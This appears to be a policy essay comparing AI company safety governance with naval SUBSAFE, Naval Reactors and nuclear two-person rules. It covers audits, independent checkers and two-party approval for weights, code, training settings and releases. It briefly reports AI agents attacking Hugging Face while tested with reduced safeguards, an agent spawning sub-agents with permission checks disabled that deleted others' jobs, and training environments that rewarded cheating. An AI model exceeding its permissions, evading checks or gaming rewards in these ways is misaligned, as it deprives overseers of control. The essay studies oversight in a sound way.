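The new office's audits found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and several components there had failed. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior specialists to examine the programme, and the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent. They found that past success had made people complacent. Staff had begun to treat standards as goals and had grown lax about ensuring that the boats matched their approved designs. The Navy concluded that compliance had to be mandatory, that engineering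 reviews had to expose and resolve problems, and that safety offices needed enough authority and freedom from outside pressure.

This episode is better evidence for the value of auditing than the loss record is. SUBSAFE had decayed for years without the loss of a boat, and the Navy learned of the decay because auditors inspected the work. The safety practices of an AI company that has gone two years without a disaster could have decayed in the same way.

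Sullivan had a different worry in 2003, that his command might not be able to keep overseeing submarine work properly. It had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, but so many others had left that the net gain was 300. An engineer who holds a warrant but has no time to study the casting will tend to sign what the contractor has written.

### How Naval Reactors stays independent

Naval Reactors mostly combines duties instead of separating them. Its director is responsible for the design, purchase, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal of the Navy's reactors. He also sets and enforces the radiation rules that protect workers and the public, which by SUBSAFE's logic means he is checking his own work.

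The law protects the programme's director. Rickover had built the programme by holding authority in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the forerunner of the Energy Department. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement by executive order, and Congress later wrote it into statute. The director is both a four-star admiral and a deputy administrator in the Energy Department. He serves for eight years, while the head of the Navy normally serves for four. An admiral who wants a ship back at sea early therefore faces a high-ranking officer who also answers to another department and will probably still be in his job after the admiral has left.

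The director also helps decide who trains, qualifies and serves on the reactors, and the captains of nuclear ships report to him directly about their propulsion plants. Since July 1949, every director has received a copy of each recommended action before it goes out. Bowman's headquarters had only about 380 people, and 50 people reported to him directly, so bad news passed through few layers to reach him. His staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable and only then considered cost and schedule. If the acceptable solutions needed more time or money, he asked for it.

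SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors differ in how many people share authority over safety. In both, someone who understands the technology can refuse approval, and the person who wants the ship on time cannot easily remove them. Naval Reactors is the riskier model to copy because a poor director would also be hard to remove.

### Who can refuse in an AI company

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes most of the large American developers, and each company writes its own framework.

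In their 2025 policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described who makes decisions. The companies revise these policies often, so the details soon go out of date.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company | The chief executive and a safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The company |
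| Who decides on releases and accepts the remaining risk? | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the safety officer together | Internal councils |
| Who audits? | Outside experts, when the company asks them | An outside reviewer, about once a year, for procedure | The company's AGI Safety Council |
| Can the chief executive overrule the safety side? | Yes, but the board can reverse the decision | Not alone, on paper | The policy does not specify |

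OpenAI's chief executive is responsible for the company's products and revenue and also decides which risks are acceptable, two jobs that SUBSAFE keeps separate. The Preparedness Framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas a SUBSAFE engineer could not approve a thin casting on the grounds that another navy had done so. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

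Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer looks most like a technical authority. The officer interprets the policy, receives reports of violations, and has to agree before the company deploys a model that might cross a danger threshold. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he was judging the results of research he helped to lead. Google DeepMind spreads the decision over several councils, which may bring in more expertise but makes it harder to tell who would be responsible for a bad approval. None of the three policies gives a safety official anything like the eight-year term of the director of Naval Reactors.

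In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full extent of their hacking ability. The remaining controls did not hold. A submarine engineer would recognise the reduced safeguards as a waiver. The reason for it was sensible, but SUBSAFE would have required someone with no stake in the test to determine what would still contain the agents and to sign off on that judgement.

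OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's defences at each stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. These are technical layers, like a submarine's valves and ballast tanks. Each works only while it is switched on, so somebody has to control who may switch it off.

### An internal audit office

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar to SUBSAFE's safety and quality assurance office. Internal auditors work inside a company but report directly to its board, and banks and listed companies have had them for decades. Outside evaluators mostly test individual AI models, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone currently checks developers' organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

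They describe three levels at which an auditor could work. At the model level, the auditor checks whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do. These findings matter most but go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering ways around a model's safeguards. At the system level, the auditor examines access controls, logs, alarms and the protection of weights. At the governance level, the auditor asks who may approve or override a release. Governance audits are the cheapest but can be badly misleading on their own. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had risk registers and procedures on file in 2017 when intruders exploited a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

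A system-level audit should catch weaknesses like the one that let an OpenAI training run continue after an alarm. The auditor would trigger a test alarm and time the response.

The office is hard to staff. A company's own engineers know its systems but may end up auditing controls they designed, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. An outside firm seems more independent, but it may hope to sell the company consulting work, and it would need to see the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues prefer to combine the two, with a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in specialists and decides how much each may see.

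That compromise has a drawback. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, and less on inspecting the evidence directly. SUBSAFE's auditors work from records too, but they also inspect a sample of the installed equipment.

Annual audits would also be too infrequent for AI companies. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days. An annual audit would therefore cover three releases, at least two of which would be out before the auditors reported. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks and continuous automated checks.

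The bigger difference from SUBSAFE is that an internal auditor reports a bad finding to the board, which may or may not act on it, whereas the Navy's safety office can block certification. An AI company could give its chief auditor similar power by requiring the auditor's signature before a release, but the auditor would then be part of the decision and could no longer audit it impartially. SUBSAFE accepts this conflict by having its safety office both audit the work and take part in the certification.

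### Checks from outside the company

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

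The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover the Hugging Face attack. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

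Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord gives each company rough counterparts to SUBSAFE's safety office and senior certifying official, but none to its technical authority, because the minimum standards are internal. None of the dated commitments entitles the safety team or the auditor to hold back a model.

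California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, has more force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims.

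SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise, so a developer can comply by making weak promises and keeping them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Publicity and the protection of dissenting staff may matter more than the fines.

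*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal from November, would have federal agencies set the standard instead of the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories. This would partly answer Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that AI has no agreed thresholds. The agencies would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable, and six months is a short time to do that.

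The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, to check safeguards while a model is being built. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories. SUBSAFE similarly assigns a naval supervising authority to each contractor.

Even an examiner with full access needs the power to refuse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December, one still a discussion draft, that would grant this power. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

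Some developers now want outside checks as well. OpenAI supports government evaluations before deployment, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. In both cases the government would test a finished model, but the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a check only at release would have missed it.

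### Who appoints and pays the checker

One objection to most of these schemes is that a checker whom the company appoints and pays is not independent. From 1985 to 2017, for example, the head metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel used in submarine hulls. The Navy's offices were properly separated, but they relied on test results from someone who worked for the supplier. The fraud was discovered when a colleague noticed altered records.

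The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and measured some of the emissions again to check their reports. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeat measurements.

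On the other hand, everybody in SUBSAFE's three offices is paid by the Navy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American power plants, gets most of its budget from fees that the plants pay. But a plant cannot choose its inspector or withhold the fee, and a programme manager cannot replace an engineer who refuses a waiver. The objection is therefore right about who appoints the auditor, but only partly right about who pays. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor and can presumably hire a different one next year. A government body could fix much of this cheaply by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests.

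Resident inspectors take this further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each power plant site, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banks. Close supervision is expensive, but it would be affordable for AI because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Inspectors at an AI company would need access to its logs, models and internal discussions more than they would need to be on site.

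Resident inspectors would not catch everything. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had them, but leaking acid still ate a hole about six inches deep through the reactor's steel lid, and workers found it only in March 2002. By then a lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the coolant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner wait until February, and its inspector general later concluded that the cost to the owner had heavily influenced that decision.

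Inspectors who spend years with the same company may also come to share its outlook or hope to work there. The Commission therefore limits them to seven years at one site. AI has few experts, and the companies pay very well. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move is improper, but a regulator that recruits from the same small group would need cooling-off periods and salaries high enough to keep its examiners.

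## Two-person control of nuclear weapons and how much a second person adds

The offices that certify a submarine can spend weeks reviewing a file before anyone goes to sea. But a technician working on a nuclear weapon can do harm in seconds, so the US armed forces put a second person in the room to check the work.

### What the rule requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies the two-person rule to any operation with a nuclear weapon. Both people must be able to catch each other's wrong acts and must know the safety and security requirements for the task. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the aim is to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

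U.S. Air Force units also have to identify "no-lone zones", where nobody may work without a second authorised person. The Defense Department's manual tells commanders to keep the number of people at the weapon to the minimum the operation needs, but it allows one person to work alone where a specific safety rule permits it. The department's 1996 wording gave alert flying as the exception, presumably because some of the aircraft had only one seat.

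### Screening and coded locks

A second person adds little protection if he is drunk or planning a theft himself. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. None of these thefts involved a complete weapon, but they explain why the armed forces screen everyone who has access to a warhead.

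The Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* requires US citizenship, a security clearance with a new investigation every five years, full qualification for the job, and continuous evaluation. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists the personal criteria, which include emotional stability, sound judgment and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". An official has to judge most of these, since no test measures them. Continuous evaluation probably matters more than the first interview, because a person who was reliable when hired may later fall into debt or start drinking.

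Two screened people could still conspire. Coded locks guard against this by requiring a code that the two don't have. Many warheads have a permissive action link, a device that blocks the arming circuits until someone enters a code, and land-based missiles need a code before launch. In some systems, crews also store critical parts separately until an order arrives.

Launch crews work under a similar rule. The Titan II, a missile the Air Force kept in underground silos until 1987, would launch only if two officers turned their keys at the same moment. The designers placed the switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

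Missile submarines long relied more on their crews. Several officers had to act together to launch, but they did not need a code from ashore to unlock the weapons. The Defense Department's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review called for coded control devices on these submarines by 1997.

### What the rule leaves out

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and does not need anyone else's agreement. The manual's standard against deliberate launch exempts launches "directed by competent authority". The officers who receive the order check that it is genuine and have a duty to refuse it if it is illegal, but nobody asks them whether a lawful order is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

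A second technician also cannot see a change to the software inside the equipment. The Department of Defense has since reissued *DoD Instruction 3150.02*, which now requires protection against unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". Nearly every dangerous act at an AI company is digital, so simply standing beside a colleague would give even less protection there.

The manual sets a failure limit for the hardware but no error rate for two-person teams. In normal conditions, the chance that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash, the limit is one in a million. Two people watching each other could not be that reliable, so the protection against an accidental nuclear explosion comes mostly from the warhead's design. The two-person rule guards mainly against mishandling and sabotage.

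### The arithmetic of a second person

Suppose a technician makes a wrong move with probability p, and a partner misses it with the same probability. If their errors are independent, both fail with probability p². With p at 0.01, the technician makes about 100 wrong moves in 10,000 acts and the partner misses about one of them, so the second person reduces uncaught errors by a factor of 100.

The standard correction to this optimistic calculation comes from the nuclear power industry. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls complete independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". Two people with the same training, looking at the same gauge, tend to make the same mistake. A checker who trusts a colleague also tends to see what he expects.

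The handbook therefore gives five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, N is the second person's error rate when working independently, and each formula gives the second person's error rate after the first person has made a mistake.

| Dependence | Second person's failure rate | With N = 0.01 | Undetected errors in 10,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | about 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.0595 | about 6 |
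| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.151 | about 15 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | about 100 |

Even low dependence lets through six times as many errors as independence does. At high dependence the second person only halves the number of errors, and at complete dependence the second person catches none.

Swain and Guttmann chose the three middle formulas because they gave believable answers. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that analysts have used the formulas for more than four decades without a documented basis for the values. Their first estimates come from students running a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they report, failing the first action moved the chance of failing the second 20 to 100 per cent of the way to certainty, so dependence in every pair was stronger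 than the handbook's moderate level.

These estimates are fragile. Each rests on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and they are biased upwards because the eight examples include no pair without a double failure. They also come from successive actions by the same student, who probably repeats his own mistakes more often than a colleague would. The handbook's formulas help show how much depends on independence, but they can't reliably predict a particular crew's error rate.

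For checkers specifically, Swain and Guttmann estimate how often a person misses someone else's error:

- 10 per cent in routine checking with a checklist, and 20 per cent without one.
- 5 per cent when the check is an unusual, one-off request.
- 1 per cent when the checker takes a separate measurement.
- About 50 per cent when one person reads the procedure aloud and checks while the other does the work.

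The reading arrangement is close to how two technicians might work on a warhead. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience in weapons production and from factory studies, in which inspectors found between 30 and 90 per cent of defects.

They also describe how a check can disappear while everyone appears to follow the rule. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a bolt in his own instructions and watch the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the figure. The assembler pulled on the wrench while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was enough. An analyst who credited the inspector with catching 90 per cent of errors would have underestimated the failure rate tenfold.

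The same difficulty arises when two nurses check a drug. According to Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), Westbrook and colleagues found in 2021 that nurses complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90 per cent of the time, but that the two checks were independent in only about 1 per cent of cases. Signature counts would therefore have made the system appear to work well.

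Swain and Guttmann use a tax return to show how to make a second check more independent. Someone who adds a column of figures downwards twice in a row is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding upwards the second time helps, and waiting a day helps more. But neither helps much with an ambiguous instruction, which the same reader will probably misread both times. This suggests that the second technician should have a separate copy of the procedure and read the gauge before hearing the first technician's answer.

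Adding checkers brings smaller and smaller gains. In an experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects, and the next two each found about 15 per cent more. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Swain and Guttmann expected less from ordinary staff, because the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. They therefore advised analysts to count no benefit from any checker beyond the second on a routine task.

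### Two people to act, one to stop

A second person can also block an act that should go ahead. If each person wrongly refuses 5 per cent of such acts, independently of the other, both will approve 90.25 per cent of them (0.95 × 0.95). The two-person rule therefore blocks 9.75 per cent, nearly twice as many as one person would.

This is a serious drawback for a nuclear force. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage explaining what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. Political leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order, and never to go off otherwise. Requiring each additional person's consent helps prevent the weapons from going off without an order, but makes it harder to ensure that they work when leaders give one.

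Requiring two people to agree makes an emergency shutdown less reliable. Suppose each of two people independently fails to recognise a real emergency 5 per cent of the time. If either can shut the equipment down, the danger continues only when both miss it, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time. If both must agree, it continues 9.75 per cent of the time. Letting either person stop the work does produce more false alarms. If each would stop needlessly 1 per cent of the time, the pair would do so about 2 per cent of the time. Where a needless stop does little harm and a wrong act is disastrous, the dangerous act should require two people and the shutdown only one.

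The Navy applies the second half of this rule on its aircraft carriers, where a single sailor can halt flight operations. The weapons manual similarly lets crews depart from the safety rules in an emergency, and even jettison a weapon according to an approved plan, but even then they may not fire one without an authenticated order.

A rule that lets one person stop an operation works only if stopping is safe. When the reactor on the submarine Thresher shut down, the crew lost the propulsion they needed to reach the surface. At an AI company, stopping a training run wastes expensive computing time but rarely puts anyone in danger, so there is a good case for letting one engineer do it.

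### Sagan's three objections

Dependence formulas treat people's behaviour as fixed, but *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argues that adding people can change it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Charles Perrow had objected that extra devices make a machine more complex, but Sagan was more concerned with how adding guards could change the way they behave.

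Sagan's first objection is common-cause failure. Each new guard is another person who might turn against the facility, and a single traitor can defeat several layers of defence. In 1984, for example, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. He also warns of shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are on duty, and of overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

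Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards should not be treated as independent components. But he points out that more people make a two-person rule possible, and that Russian guard forces use a three-person rule. I think this largely answers the worry about traitors for the two-person rule. Adding a second guard doubles the number of people who could rob a vault if either can open it alone, but makes robbery harder if both must turn their keys together.

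Shirking, where workers take less care because someone checks their work, is harder to dismiss. Swain and Guttmann thought it a misconception that shirking could make a check do more harm than good, and they knew of no case where it had. By their own figures, a worker would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit of a checker who misses 10 per cent of them, but only twice as many if the checker misses half.

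Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) used Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a guarded site. In the simulation, adding guards made security worse through common-cause failure, and shirking aggravated the effect, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Because these results follow from the simulation's assumptions, they cannot establish how real guards behave. At a Stanford event recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan acknowledged that his exchange with Bunn had been fairly theoretical and that good empirical work on insiders was lacking.

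### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 the Air Force made a mistake that is a rough test of Sagan's objections. The facts come mainly from the Air Force's investigation, which Major General Richard Newton summarised that October, and from a Defense Science Board report of February 2008.

Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale in Louisiana for disposal. Technicians replaced the nuclear warheads with dummies, and a B-52 bomber then carried twelve missiles at a time, six on a pylon under each wing. The crews had already moved more than 200 missiles this way. For one flight, planners had replaced one pylon with another, but the storage crew was using a schedule that did not show the change. On 29 August the crew took out one pylon whose missiles had dummy warheads and one whose six missiles still had nuclear warheads.

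Several checks should have caught the error:

1. The storage crew had to examine the missiles before releasing them, but did not examine all of them.
2. The crew of the trailer that collected the pylons had to make its own inspection. It started hooking them up while the storage crew was still at work, and did not look.
3. The munitions control centre had to check the pylon's status in its database, and did not.
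4. The next morning, a navigator had to inspect the missiles on the aircraft. He made a spot check on the right-hand pylon, which held the dummies, and accepted the whole load.

The bomber had stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. On 30 August it flew to Barksdale, Louisiana, with six warheads that nobody on board knew about, and sat there for about nine hours before a crew came to unload it. One of the crew noticed something odd about some of the missiles, and a supervisor confirmed that the warheads were real, after about 36 hours in which nobody had known where they were.

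If each of the four checks had independently missed a live warhead 1 per cent of the time, a wrong pylon would have got past all of them once in 100 million attempts. With high dependence between successive checks, it would have done so about once in 780 attempts. One incident is not enough to establish the true rate, but it is far more likely at the second rate than at the first.

Common-cause failure explains most of what happened. There was no traitor, but everyone believed that missiles on these flights carried dummy warheads, and the out-of-date schedule supported that belief. Each crew that handled the pylon without objecting gave the next crew another reason to think it was safe.

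The trailer crew and the navigator both behaved as though somebody else had already checked, which suggests shirking but doesn't prove it. The Air Force investigation found that adherence to weapons-handling standards had declined at both bases, so the crews might have skipped the checks even if nobody else had been responsible for them.

The evidence for overcompensation is weaker. Minot stored missiles with nuclear warheads alongside missiles without them, which is reasonable only if the checks work, but the public findings do not show that anyone chose this arrangement because they trusted the checks.

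Personnel screening did not help, because it selects trustworthy people and the people involved were not disloyal. A larger crew would not have helped much either, because several people were already around the missiles. The two-person rule requires people who can detect a wrong act, but they cannot detect one if they do not look. After the Minot flight, about 65 airmen lost their certification to handle nuclear weapons. In 2009 the Air Force created a new command to strengthen its nuclear programmes, following what Inside Defense describes as two notable nuclear-related mishaps, one of which was the Minot flight.

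Checks that work in different ways are a better defence against a shared false belief. The 2014 manual requires that, before a test flight with a dummy weapon, crews use three methods together to confirm that no real warhead is inside. They inspect tamper-evident seals and serial numbers, look for physical or electrical features that distinguish the dummy, and measure its radiation. They must repeat the radiation measurement several times, as close to the test as practical, so the result does not depend on what the previous crew believed.

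## Two-person approval for model weights, code and releases

At Minot, nothing physically stopped a crew from moving missiles that nobody had inspected. An AI company can set up its computers to block copying a file or running a change until a second person approves. But that person can still easily approve a request without reading it, because the software records only the click on "approve".

| Act | What the second person sees | What enforces the rule | How it becomes a formality |
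|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | A name and a written reason | The access system withholds the credentials | All the reasons sound alike |
| Changing production code | The lines added and removed | The code repository refuses unapproved changes | The reviewer skims a long change because the tests passed |
| Changing a training configuration | The new settings and perhaps some sample tasks | A launch tool, if the company has built one that checks | The harm appears only after training, so there is little to object to |
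| Granting an agent new permissions | A command or a list of tools | The agent's software waits for an answer | The user approves everything, or tells the software to stop asking |
| Releasing a model | Reports on tests and safeguards | Mostly company policy | The launch date is already fixed |

### Copying the weights

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described its system for controlling access to model weights. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second party must authorise the request when it is made. The permission expires after a limited time. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the same control for weights and "other sensitive resources". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights, but does not explain who approves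 or what they check.

When two technicians work on a warhead, the second watches the first until the job is finished. Anthropic's approver authorises a period of access but, going by the published description, does not watch what the colleague does with it. A thief could give the same believable reason for access as an honest engineer, such as "debugging a checkpoint".

Anthropic's limits on outgoing data partly make up for this. The weights of a large model run to several terabytes, so a slow connection makes them slow to steal. If the limit were 100 megabits a second, copying two terabytes would take about 44 hours, during which an alarm could go off. The limit works even if the approver believed a false story.

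The approval rule also does not cover accounts with standing access, which can reach the weights at any time without a request. The number of such accounts therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the approvals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, but does not give the remaining number.

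The usual yardstick for weight security is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They define five levels by the attacker a company could stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals looking for easy targets.
3. Crime syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the leading cyber powers.
5. Those powers' top-priority operations.

Google DeepMind used this scale in its 2025 framework, recommending level two for models that could help with biological weapons and level four for models that could automate AI research. The SL5 Task Force has since begun drafting detailed requirements for level five.

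Anthropic's third tier, ASL-3, has a name similar to RAND's third level but covers fewer insiders. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not promise that ASL-3 will stop the employees who use the two-party system. Anthropic says the system's purpose is to make a hacker who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights.

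The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, with RAND's fourth security level and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. A two-person rule could meet that standard only if the second person could safely refuse the chief executive. Anthropic writes in the same policy that, on its own, it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations.

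Outsiders cannot tell how many exceptions the present rule has. Anthropic removed a footnote to the two-party control from the public version of its February report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the next report, counts ten weight-security controls, six of which have redacted caveats. The redactions may be sensible, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but only people to whom the company gives access can check the exceptions.

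### Reviewing code

Code review is the oldest two-person rule in software. A programmer proposes a change, a colleague reads the added and removed lines, and the repository accepts the change only after the colleague approves. For code that handles weights and security, Anthropic's 2025 report describes extra reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures showing who submitted each one, and a named team responsible for each critical part.

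Code reviewers miss many defects. In a 2001 survey of the evidence, Barry Boehm and Victor Basili estimated that peer review catches about 60 per cent of defects, with individual studies ranging from 31 to 93 per cent. Much of that evidence came from formal inspections, in which several people prepared separately and then met to go through the code. Modern review is quicker and often has other aims. When Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied reviews at Microsoft in 2013, only about one comment in seven concerned a defect, although programmers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing.

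Security flaws seem to be even harder for reviewers to catch. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found them all, and about a fifth found none. More experienced reviewers did not reliably do better.

The code a reviewer reads may also differ from the code the computer will run. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the software while the company's build system was assembling it, so a programmer reading the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic's build pipeline checks signatures to guard against this kind of substitution.

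AI models increasingly take part in code review. In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude was helping to review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files. By August 2026, Anthropic also had automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they merged. Its staff also use Claude to write code, so the same model can write and review a change before a human approves it.

### Training settings and agent permissions

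A one-line change to a training configuration can alter everything the model learns. The reviewer can't see that effect by reading the line, and it may appear weeks later, if the tests catch it at all.

A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task and a way of scoring it, and a faulty one can reward cheating. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so in April 2026 it froze changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to be certified again. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix.

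Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could go further and require a second person to approve each dismissal, since dismissing a flag lets a suspected fault through.

Permissions for agents are harder to review because there are so many of them. Before Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs a command that the user has not already allowed, it usually shows the user the command for approval. But Anthropic found that most of its own users automatically approved code changes and simple commands. Even when the prompt works, only one person approves the command, and that person wants the task done.

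Old permissions can also let an agent act without asking anyone for approval. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from the August report in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this, because nothing was monitoring it. A second approver would not have helped, since no request reached a person. An expiry date on the old permission might have helped, as it does for access to weights.

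*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a much heavier approval process for a possible government AI project. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve new training and any expansion of an AI system's permissions. The board could not rule on every command, but it could decide whether agents may ever access the weights, the training rewards or the approval system itself. Access to the approval system matters most, because an agent or administrator who can edit it can remove the two-person requirement from everything else.

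### Releasing a model

Release decisions usually involve more than two people, but they mostly read what others have written. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, which the company's internal safety group reads before advising the leadership. If both reports rely on the same flawed test, everyone who reads them afterwards relies on it too.

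OpenAI's 2026 framework also usefully requires the company to document why it considers the risks acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If the justification is that the model cannot find new software flaws without help, anyone who later sees it find one without help knows that the approval should be reviewed.

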